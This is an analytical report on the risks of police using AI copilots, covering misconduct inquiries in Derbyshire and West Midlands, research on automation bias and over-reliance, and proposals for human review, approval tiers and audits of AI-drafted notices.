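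On the question of misconduct, Cooke stressed that he was inspecting the force, not investigating individuals, and he saw nothing that pointed to malign intent. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, has been investigating West Midlands officers, staff and the former chief constable. Its *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026) updated MPs on the investigation in August. It is unclear whether the intelligence manager had permission to use Microsoft Copilot for this kind of research. Guildford's statement that the force did not use AI suggests that its leaders had not considered the question.

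### Derbyshire: the criminal inquiry

In June 2026 it emerged that Derbyshire Constabulary was investigating an officer on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. The officer allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases (Henrys, *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*). The force did not name a tool, but Thorne refers to an AI chatbot.

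The phrase "evidential material" is vague. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, a Polish report based on the Financial Times, notes that it could include witness statements and that the force declined to give details. Such material isn't necessarily false, since an officer who had a chatbot turn a genuine interview into a statement would also have created evidential material with AI. By calling the evidence fake, the IBTimes UK headline *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* goes further than the force did. Rzeczpospolita also reports that Alex Murray, the head of the national police centre PoliceAI, had told some forces to stop using chatbots to turn interviews into statements because he was unsure of the technology's accuracy.

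Thorne gives a more specific and more serious account. The detective allegedly instructed the chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review. If the allegation is true, the output may have been false or slanted. A summary with no false statements can still mislead a prosecutor by leaving out everything that helps the suspect.

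A supervisor and a prosecutor would normally see such paperwork before a suspect is charged, but neither would be likely to notice a slanted summary without checking it against the interviews. It is unclear who, if anyone, approved the Derbyshire documents. IBTimes UK reports that concerns raised inside the force brought the matter to light. Colleagues who know a case are better placed than outsiders to see that its paperwork is wrong.

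The force took the officer off frontline duties, and Thorne describes the detective as suspended. The Crown Prosecution Service contacted defence teams and courts in cases that might be affected. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reports that police had made no arrests, and Thorne later wrote that prosecutors had brought no charges. The reviews may leave every conviction in place. Murray said that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse, but he said this before the Derbyshire inquiry became public.

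### Derbyshire: the senior detective's decisions

The other Derbyshire case concerns Microsoft Copilot. According to the IOPC (2026), in May 2025 the force authorised officers to use it to draft reports and summarise information, provided they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is investigating allegations that a detective entered such data and used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions.

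In a British investigation, a policy decision is a recorded choice, such as whom to arrest first or which line of inquiry to drop. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the officer is a detective chief inspector and that the allegations concern decision logs. In these logs, officers record why they took each step in an investigation, and defence lawyers may later examine them.

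The published allegations do not include a claim that Microsoft Copilot got a fact wrong. But a decision log could be accurate in every detail and still mislead readers about whose reasoning it records. In an invented example, the officer in Meera's case freezes Kavita Pawar's account on a hunch, then asks an assistant to explain why the freeze was necessary and proportionate, and records the answer in the decision log. The answer may be sensible, but the officer never weighed it, and a court relying on the log would be judging reasons that played no part in the decision. There is no finding that the Derbyshire detective did anything like this.

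An error in a risk assessment can hurt somebody long before a lawyer reads the file, because the assessment may determine whether police warn a victim or how quickly they look for a suspect. The IOPC has not said which cases the detective used AI in, or whether anybody was harmed.

The force's conditions also look difficult to follow. Most police reports contain operational or personal data, so an officer who obeyed them could use Microsoft Copilot for a training note or a general circular but for very little casework. This makes smaller breaches likely, though it wouldn't excuse somebody who used Copilot to assess risk in a live case. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without realising it where policies are unclear.

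This kind of use is harder to catch in a senior officer, because a detective chief inspector often supervises other people's work and few colleagues would question the reasoning in such an officer's log. An internal review picked up this case. LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026) reports that Derbyshire referred the matter to the watchdog on 23 June and that the investigation began in August. The investigation covers the detective's use of the tool from May 2025 to June 2026, almost the whole period since the force first allowed it. The detective is under investigation for gross misconduct, which can end in dismissal. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported on 23 October that there had been no finding.

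The two Derbyshire inquiries probably concern different people. HuffPost Greece, drawing on the BBC, describes the subject of the June criminal inquiry as another officer. The IOPC's announcement doesn't mention that inquiry, and the force's reported statements don't confirm whether the officers are different. The inquiries have similar dates, and confusing them would be unfair to both officers. Nobody has publicly accused the senior detective of creating evidence, and no public claim in the criminal inquiry concerns decision logs.

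### Why few failures come to light

None of these cases involves a purpose-built cybercrime copilot, but that does not show that such copilots are reliable. Public information about MahaCrimeOS AI, DeepEye and the Andhra Pradesh modules comes mostly from their makers, the police and launch coverage, all of which are unlikely to report failures. The tools are also new, so failures have had little time to surface.

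Some errors are much easier to notice than others. TechSpot describes an AI-written report in Utah that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film in the background. Somebody caught that error before the report was submitted. The false claim that West Ham had played Maccabi Tel Aviv survived for months, although anybody who knows football could have checked it. An account number ending in 502786 instead of 502746 is harder to notice, because it doesn't look absurd and can't be checked against public records.

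A person harmed by an AI error is badly placed to expose it. A teacher whose bank has frozen his savings knows that something has gone wrong, but not that software misread a handwritten digit. If he complains, the bank may release the money, and the police can then close the matter as a typing error, perhaps believing that it was one. An ordinary complaint like this gets far less attention than the West Midlands case did. In that case, MPs, inspectors and journalists were all asking where a single false sentence had come from, and the force still gave Parliament two explanations before it found the right one.

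Official records also miss many failures. The IOPC says it is running two independent investigations into AI-related gross misconduct and knows of other cases that forces have handled themselves without referring them. Dorset Police, asked about staff who had misused AI at work, reported no disciplinary proceedings between January 2023 and May 2026. But signing a notice with a misread account number would normally be a mistake rather than misconduct, so a force with hundreds of such notices could truthfully report no proceedings.

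The absence of reports can prove little, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a force sends out 10,000 notices drafted by a copilot, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, name the wrong account. Suppose also that the police trace one in ten of these errors to the copilot, and that one in 20 of the traced errors becomes public. Each wrong notice then has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming public, so the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent.

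Police forces could get better evidence from banks' replies to their notices. When a bank replies that an account doesn't exist, or that the name and number don't match, it has checked the notice against records the copilot didn't have. A force could count these replies before and after introducing a copilot and look up the source document for each one. The count would still miss some wrong account numbers that belong to real customers.

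## Why officers miss errors in AI drafts

Even an experienced officer may sign a notice to freeze the account ending in 502786 without checking it against Meera Joshi's handwritten note, which has the correct number and may be in the same folder. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo gives no error counts. The officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, and no real case depended on their corrections, so officers who have practised the task may do better.

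### How an error gets past a reader

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later spread to software that advises doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained the bias as a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that their review found people are especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice themselves when they have a lot else to think about.

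People make what psychologists call a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it. The officer in Meera's case makes one by accepting 7 March as the date of her second payment just after hearing her say that she discovered the app in June.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines an omission error as a failure to act because the software did not prompt the person to. The officer makes this error by not writing to Bank C because the copilot drafted no notice to it. When Kramer and colleagues tested LLM summaries of 50 real cyber incidents with 18 security analysts, the summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Security analysts in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) used to worry mainly about false alarms,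 but as they delegate more to LLMs, they increasingly fear missing real attacks.

Anchoring means that the first account a person reads or hears influences how they interpret later evidence. Suppose the officer reads the copilot's draft before interviewing Meera, and the draft wrongly says she gave Rohan a one-time password. The officer asks, "When did you give him the password?" Meera thinks the officer means the login for the app and answers, "When I installed it." She now seems to have confirmed the false detail.

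A false report can also distort people's memory of evidence they have seen themselves. In *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), volunteers watched body-worn camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. According to Discover, the report misled people even where the footage did not support it, and more so if they identified with the police.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, ran a similar test with an AI-generated report. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report, which contained false details for some participants and was accurate for others. The false details impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, again most strongly among those who identified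 with the police. Reading the accurate summary first did not fully protect them. An officer who interviews Meera on Monday and reads the draft on Tuesday could therefore falsely remember her mentioning a password.

Fluent prose may also hide errors. Spelling mistakes in a hastily typed letter prompt a second look, but a copilot's notice looks equally polished whether the account number is right or wrong. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that an AI-drafted report was better than any he could have written and "100% accurate" (Fortune, 2024). Yet it included a fact he did not remember hearing, the colour of the suspects' car. He may have checked the recording, but his memory alone could not have told him that the report was fully accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.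 Officers may find it even harder to notice wording that matches their own habits. Calder and colleagues warn that models can reproduce victim-blaming language from their training data or from officers' own statements. An officer who privately thinks Meera was greedy may not notice that the draft implies it.

An officer may accept a cited claim without checking it. For example, an officer who sees a working link to section 319 of the BNS beside the June transfer may not ask whether that section was in force when the transfer was made. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

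Lawyers make the same mistake despite their training. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) counts more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Automatic checkers catch only some of these errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) summarises a test in which AI models reliably found non-existent cases planted in legal briefs, but not citations that misrepresented what a real case said.

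Finally, officers may check less carefully as they see more correct drafts. After 30 accurate notices in a row, an officer might only glance at the bank's name on the next one and miss the wrong digit below it. However, a 2026 experiment suggests that much of the trust is there from the start.

### What people do with wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers instructed the LLM to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

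Some participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. They followed the always-right model 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Participants without this feedback were much worse at telling the two apart. The always-wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent, a difference the researchers do not treat as meaningful. People tended to rely heavily on the models from the first conversations and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

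Officers may still check less over time, since five conversations cannot show what happens over months of use. But if officers start with high trust in the copilot, the first week may be as risky as the tenth, and a force cannot assume that new users will be careful.

The experiment probably overstates how often an officer would accept a wrong account number. Undergraduates in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and participants in the main study were not allowed to look anything up, whereas an officer can check the bank statement. The results may apply better when the copilot suggests a suspect, because no single document settles the question and the officer may discuss the evidence with the copilot. In the study, conversation persuaded participants much more than a one-line hint giving the model's answer.

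Officers get some of the feedback that helped these participants, but it comes late and is often misleading. For example, a bank's confirmation that it has frozen an account looks like success even if the account belongs to someone unconnected to the crime.

A supervisor's approval is meant to be a second check. In a study by the criminologist Ian Adams and others, 92 American supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, reviewed 80 police reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, officers had drafted 20 of them with Axon's Draft One, which works from body-worn camera audio. The supervisors identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They rated those reports as less accurate, at about the 36th percentile instead of the 50th, yet approved them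 at the same rate as the others, about 22 per cent.

These supervisors rejected nearly four reports in five, so they were not approving reports automatically. The AI-assisted reports seemed less accurate, but this did not affect the decision to approve them. The tool works only from a transcript, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. Supervisors rated its reports as less complete, but this did not lower the approval rate either.

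The accuracy finding is not very strong. Its p-value was 0.038, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. The study reports estimates for six dimensions of quality, and a strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. All six estimates were in the same direction, but the same people rated all six dimensions, so the ratings are not independent evidence. They also measure how accurate the reports seemed rather than how many errors they contained. Still, the reviewers were doing part of their normal job on real police reports, so the study is more relevant to police work than a general-knowledge quiz.

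### Expertise and workload

Officers who need help with cyber law may be the least able to recognise a wrong answer. For example, a draft notice might ask an internet provider which customer was using port 443. An experienced investigator knows that this is usually the website's port, not the customer's, but to a beginner the precise number makes the notice seem more thorough.

The clearest measurement of how expertise affects over-reliance comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

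| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was correct, the inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as the experts, so a trial that used only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the advice was wrong, the experts were more than twice as likely to be right as the inexperienced radiologists, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The study used neither an LLM nor a real AI system. Because reading an X-ray requires judgement, the results are more relevant to choosing an offence or a suspect than to comparing two account numbers.

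*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify. If the same holds for police, officers will defer most on leads from call records, which take longer to check than a name or a date.

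Specialists can be more selective. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency over 16 sessions. The analysts' tool, which is not an LLM, ranks sexual offences by the likelihood that the same person committed them. The analysts used its predictions selectively and often checked them against the offenders' recorded behaviour. This is encouraging because they were working with real crime data. But they were volunteers whose eye movements were being tracked, which would make most people more careful than usual. Their screen also showed each crime's behaviours side by side, which made checking easy.

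A heavy workload can make an expert behave more like a novice. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) links overtime and large caseloads to stress, which increases the risk of police errors. Sangita Gawande of the Nagpur Rural police told Lim that she saw two or three cybercrime cases a month when she started seven years ago, and has seen about 200 a month for the past two years. She said MahaCrimeOS AI lets her finish reports faster and leaves her time to look at each case. If so, the copilot may reduce errors by giving her time to check. But her colleague Ashish Singh Thakur now handles seven or eight cases a month instead of one. If the time saved goes into extra cases, officers will have more drafts to check and no extra time to check them.

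### Confidence and skill in Nagpur

Poddar, who heads the company behind MahaCrimeOS AI, told Lim that the copilot builds professional capability, which leads to more self-confidence and better decisions. Gawande also said she felt more confident. This confidence may be real and worth having, but Lim reports no test of whether decisions improved.

There is some evidence that an LLM can help non-experts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to pick out phishing emails. Another 24, who studied or researched cybersecurity but were not professional analysts, looked for intrusions in network records. Everyone worked on some examples alone, then on others with an LLM. In the intrusion task, participants caught 58.5 per cent of attacks alone and 75 per cent with the model, which caught only half by itself. Practice may explain some of this gain, since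 the unaided examples came first.

Tariq and colleagues also suggest that working with an LLM teaches people the task, because those who started the phishing task with the model kept improving when they continued alone. But people who started alone also improved, so the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise. With only three emails in each phase, the study cannot show that anyone acquired a lasting skill.

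A police force could test the Nagpur claim by asking officers to solve short cybercrime cases and state how confident they are in each answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that before using the copilot officers are 55 per cent confident on average and get 60 per cent of the cases right. Six months later, working with the copilot, they are 85 per cent confident and get 65 per cent right. They have gone from underestimating their accuracy by 5 percentage points to overestimating it by 20, so they will probably ask for help less often in the cases they get wrong.

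Measuring the officers' skill requires another test with the copilot switched off. If they then get 58 per cent of comparable cases right, they have learned nothing that lasts without the tool. The force might reasonably accept that, as most people accept being worse at arithmetic without a calculator. But the officers also have to judge whether the copilot is right, and their unaided score is a better guide to how well they can do that. Some of the cases they do with the copilot should include wrong suggestions, because correct ones can hide a lack of expertise, as the radiologists showed.

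### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a warning that the AI may be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested one on questions from the American law school admission test and on numerical estimates. For the estimates, the researchers measured the weight that people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer guesses that a fraud had 20 victims, the copilot suggests 60 and the officer settles on 50, the officer has moved 30/40 of the way from the first guess to the copilot's figure, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice completely. Fewer people had weights close to 1 when they saw a disclaimer, and highlighting uncertain parts of the answer had a similar effect. But results differed between the two tasks and, according to the study, may not carry over to others.

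Officers who rely less on a copilot end up with more accurate drafts only if most of the advice they reject is wrong. Suppose a copilot gets 90 of 100 drafts right. An officer who accepts them all ends up with 90 correct drafts, while a more suspicious officer who fixes all ten errors but also makes 15 correct drafts wrong ends up with 85. The suspicious officer may still do less harm if the ten errors would have frozen strangers' accounts and the 15 new ones only delay requests for records.

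People do reject correct advice. In Tariq and colleagues' study, participants kept their own wrong answer against the model's correct advice in 14 cases and switched to the model's correct answer in 28. They gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in only 8 cases. This does not show that they were more prone to under-rely than to over-rely, because only 9 per cent of the model's responses in the phishing task and 13 per cent in the intrusion task were wrong, which left far fewer chances to over-rely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The doctors may also have rejected correct advice.

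Adding explanations to AI answers may not help officers catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. An LLM's explanation usually supports its answer, even when the answer is wrong. People did rely less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. For example, if a copilot writes that Meera first heard of the app in June but made a payment in March, the officer can catch the contradiction, provided the two dates appear close together.

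Confidence labels work only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were about 4.8 times as high when its tone was definite, although the model may have sounded surer about the easier emails. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure".

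Recent Indian evidence suggests that AI models can give wrong answers about amended law with high confidence. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer AI services 60 contract law problems and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a rating of 9 or 10 in 6.7 per cent of cases, Perplexity in 15 per cent and Meta AI in 31.7 per cent. Meta AI's average rating was 9.1, which leaves little room to separate sound answers from doubtful ones. All three did worst on the ten problems about recent changes in the law, where they got 50 to 70 per cent right. The prompt told the services to give a definite verdict as a "Senior Jurist", which may have inflated the ratings. A police force should at least compare a copilot's confidence labels with its errors on the new criminal codes before showing the labels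 to officers.

Making officers form their own view before they see the copilot's is not enough by itself to prevent anchoring. Everyone in the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues answered the questions alone first, and the always-wrong model still persuaded those without feedback almost half the time. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. According to *Is That Clear?*, measures that encourage deliberation can reduce over-reliance, though users rate them less favourably. An officer with 40 notices to send would surely resent drafting each one before seeing the copilot's version, but naming the likely offences or suspects first would take only a minute or two.

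Another approach is to show the case for both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw LLM-written arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. This result was exploratory and needs a fresh test. If it holds up, it would support showing the innocent explanation of Kavita Pawar's calls beside the incriminating one.

The evidence for showing source passages is stronger than the evidence for showing explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that even random citations increase trust, but the results probably differ because of whether people use the sources. Reference numbers can reassure a reader who opens none of the sources,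 whereas an officer who sees an image of Meera's handwritten account number beside the typed one can hardly avoid comparing them. Highlighting the source of each sentence cannot reveal an omission, such as a missing notice to Bank C, because the draft contains no sentence about it.

Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards on their AI-generated police report. Some participants looked for errors and others watched the body-worn camera footage. The article's abstract describes the safeguards as "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports only "partial protection". The weaker wording fits better with the 2017 study, in which a false report misled people despite the footage. Most fraud complaints have no footage, so officers usually can't use the second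 safeguard in those cases.

Encountering errors may also make people more careful. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had come across none. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the experience may not be what made them careful.

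*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with notes from consultations without it. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. This is a useful corrective to laboratory studies of over-reliance, in which the advice is often wrong. But comparing notes in bulk could easily miss a few copied errors, just as a police force's notices could look normal overall even if one named the account of someone unconnected to the case.

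## What an officer's review has to include

The case file repeats the copilot's misreading of Meera Joshi's handwritten note, so an officer who approves the notice to freeze the account ending in 502786 without opening the note has not really reviewed the notice. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* quotes judicial advice that a real human must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. An officer can approve a draft with one click, but verifying it requires the source, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the authority to reject the draft.

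### Four conditions and an approval button

The source means the original document, not the case file that the copilot filled in from it. Thorne points out that judging a text to be reasonable is a weaker safeguard than checking it against the evidence. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, adds that officers must know which data a tool's outputs come from so they can explain their decisions.

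The skills an officer needs to review a draft depend on what it contains. Anyone who reads Devanagari numerals can compare two account numbers, but choosing between two penal codes takes legal knowledge. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they ran with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), where participants tried LLM tools for transcription, translation and summaries. One participant asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?" and added that it couldn't be just anyone.

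Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving experienced officers access first. But a copilot like MahaCrimeOS AI is appealing partly because it helps officers who have never handled a cybercrime case. One compromise would be to let beginners draft with the copilot and have an experienced investigator approve the offences and leads.

Review takes time out of somebody's shift. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* lists the person who uses the AI's output, and the capacity to act on that output when it arrives faster, among the costs a force should plan for. If a copilot drafts 40 notices in a few minutes, someone still has to spend time reading them.

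Authority means that the officer can send a draft back without asking permission or being penalised. The College expects officers to use professional judgement about when to depart from an AI tool's recommendation. Officers will find that difficult if their inspector counts the notices they send each day.

A compulsory approval button can fail to meet any of these conditions. Suppose a constable in his first week at a station has an hour to review 60 draft notices, which leaves a minute for each. The screen shows each notice but not the complaint behind it, and he has never used a bank statement as evidence. He also needs the inspector's consent to reject a notice. He approves them all, and the software records each one as reviewed by a human.

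Researchers led by Northumbria University mapped 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales and found that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives false assurance. In the constable's case, the record itself may do harm, because a supervisor who sees that somebody has approved a notice has less reason to recheck it.

### What to check in each kind of draft

An officer should check a draft complaint against its sources in both directions. Looking for each of the draft's statements in Meera's documents exposes additions. The draft mentions a one-time password, but none of the documents do, so the officer must ask her about that sentence or delete it. Looking for each fact from the documents in the draft exposes omissions, such as the 10,000 rupees she received from Bank C.

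The layout of a draft can make this easier. The workshop participants who tried a tool for summarising police video preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, partly because they thought readers would be less likely to build a story around the bullet points. For Meera's complaint, the equivalent is a dated list of payments and messages, each linked to its document. Ogbonna and colleagues also want the tools to leave out interpretation. An officer can check from a recording that a suspect entered a room at 5:03 pm, but not that he walked in "suspiciously".

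For each offence in a draft FIR, the officer should open the official text, confirm that the section was in force on the day of the act, and match each element of the offence to a fact in the file. These checks are still needed when the copilot is limited to approved sources, because one restricted to official Indian statutes could still pick the wrong code for Meera's payment of 28 June. CoPA, an assistant for British officers, draws only on nationally agreed material from bodies such as the College of Policing and the Crown Prosecution Service. The College's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* describes pilots in two forces and a plan to compare CoPA's accuracy with that of other assistants.

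The officer has to verify every identifier in a notice: the account number, the holder's name, the transaction reference, the amount and the dates. Notices to internet providers also need the time zone and the customer's port. The best way to check a long number is to retype it from the source before looking at the copilot's version. The officer types the account number from Meera's note into an empty box, and the software compares it with the copilot's number.

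Suppose the copilot gets 3 per cent of account numbers wrong and the officer mistypes 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.03 per cent of notices, and the software will still detect a mismatch unless they have made the same mistake. The errors won't be fully independent, because both a person and a program can misread an untidy ४. Retyping also can't reveal a digit that Meera herself copied wrongly from the chat, but her bank can find that error by looking up the receiving account from the transaction reference.

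Retyping the account number deliberately slows the officer down. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI, the national police centre, set standards requiring suppliers to build in such "deliberate frictions". Northumbria's researchers warn that linked AI systems can inherit and compound earlier errors, so the best time to retype the number is before the copilot drafts anything, while it is still in a single field of the case file. An error fixed there will not reach the letters that use the number.

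A lead needs independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come from the record that produced the lead. Kavita Pawar's phone number appears on two account-opening forms. If an internet search for that number returns her name, the officer has learned whose number it is but has no further evidence that she controls the accounts. A camera image of whoever withdrew the money would be independent evidence.

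### Who should approve what

The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) advises forces to weigh the harm of a tool's errors in the setting where they use it. A force can tolerate sending anti-burglary leaflets to one postcode too many, but should have very little tolerance for missing somebody at risk of death. A force can use the same reasoning to decide who approves a copilot's output, if it also considers whether the harm can be undone.

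| Action | Harm if the draft is wrong | Can police undo it? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | The next officer inherits the error | Yes, once somebody notices | The officer who uses it |
| Request to preserve records or footage | A company keeps data that police don't need | Yes | Investigating officer, at once |
| Request for records | Police read a stranger's bank statement | Only in part | Investigating officer, after verifying every identifier |
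| Hold on the disputed sum | A stranger cannot use some of their money | Mostly, if police act quickly | Investigating officer, with a second person's check the same day |
| Freeze on a whole account | A stranger cannot pay rent or wages | The freeze, but often not its consequences | Supervisor who has opened the source |
| Search or arrest | Somebody loses privacy, liberty or reputation | No | Senior officer, on evidence independent of the copilot |

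These steps are a proposal for a case like Meera's, and the law may require an officer of a particular rank or a court order for some of them. Section 106(1) of India's procedure code lets an investigating officer issue a freeze notice, so a force that also wants a supervisor's approval has to add that rule itself.

Waiting for a supervisor gives the fraudster time to move the money. Holding only the disputed sum avoids most of this problem, because it secures Meera's 350,000 rupees at Bank B and leaves the rest of the account usable while a second person checks the number.

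Internal summaries come first in the table because they are easy to correct, but a workshop participant worried that a false statement in a handover summary would persist because the next officer would rely on it. An officer therefore needs to recheck a fact from a summary at the source before using it in a notice. An arrest is much harder to correct, and an officer should be able to justify one without mentioning the copilot.

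### How many errors get through

Suppose, with invented figures, that a station drafts 200 notices a month and 3 per cent of them contain an error. The average number of wrong notices that survive review is:

notices × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

At an error rate of 3 per cent, 200 drafts contain 6 errors on average. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of them let 1.8 through, and reviewers who catch 40 per cent let 3.6 through. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong notice goes out is 84 per cent with the first group of reviewers and 97 per cent with the second. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, reviewers would have to catch more than 98 per cent of the errors.

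A more accurate copilot would help, but perhaps less than its error rate suggests. Northumbria's researchers warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but reviewers then check less carefully and catch only 10 per cent of the remaining errors. On average, 200 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 1.8 wrong notices would still go out, as many as before, even though the vendor could truthfully report that the copilot makes a third as many errors.

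Checking is also slow. At five minutes each, 200 notices take almost 17 hours. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors find 4.2 in that time, or about one every four hours.

This strengthens the objection that a full review removes the time saving. Thorne concedes that independent checks would use up some of the time AI saves, but argues that this may be necessary in criminal justice. Whether the copilot still saves time depends on how the police wrote their letters before. If an officer needs 15 minutes to type one, 200 letters take 50 hours. If a copilot drafts each letter in a minute and an officer checks it for five, they take 20 hours. But if officers can already fill in and check a good template in five minutes, the letters take less than 17 hours and the copilot makes the work slower.

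A force can recover part of the time by varying the checks with the risk. Suppose 20 of the 200 notices restrict somebody's money and the other 180 ask for records. If the force spends 15 minutes on each of the 20, including a second reader's check, and two minutes verifying the identifiers in each of the 180, the total is 660 minutes, or 11 hours. That is about a third less time than a uniform five-minute check would take, and the riskiest notices get three times as long.

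The officer still has to do the two-minute check carefully, because a wrong account number in a records request can put a stranger's name in the case file.

Ogbonna and colleagues warn evaluators against treating time savings as proof of success, because officers may be saving time by accepting whatever the LLM writes. They add that a lack of savings may mean that officers are thinking about the output. But a copilot may also save no time because it works badly. A force can't tell which explanation is right from the time alone, so it has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

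### Audits and planted errors

In an audit, software selects a random sample of approved notices, and a person who had no part in them checks each against its sources. The sample has to be random because officers who select their own work will probably submit the tidiest files. The audit estimates how many wrong notices get past the reviewers.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If 3 per cent of draft notices contain an error and review catches 70 per cent of those errors, 0.9 per cent of notices go out wrong. An audit of 20 notices would find no errors about 83 per cent of the time. The auditor would need about 330 notices to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which is more than the station sends in a month. Several stations could pool their results, or one station could add up its audits over a year. Freezes are few and serious enough for the auditor to check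 every one.

Auditors should also record how serious each error is. A workshop participant said that a transcript with 95 per cent accuracy might have lost a confession, while one with 80 per cent might only be missing "ums and ahs". A simple error rate counts a misspelt branch name and a wrong account number equally, but only the wrong account number could lead to a stranger's savings being frozen.

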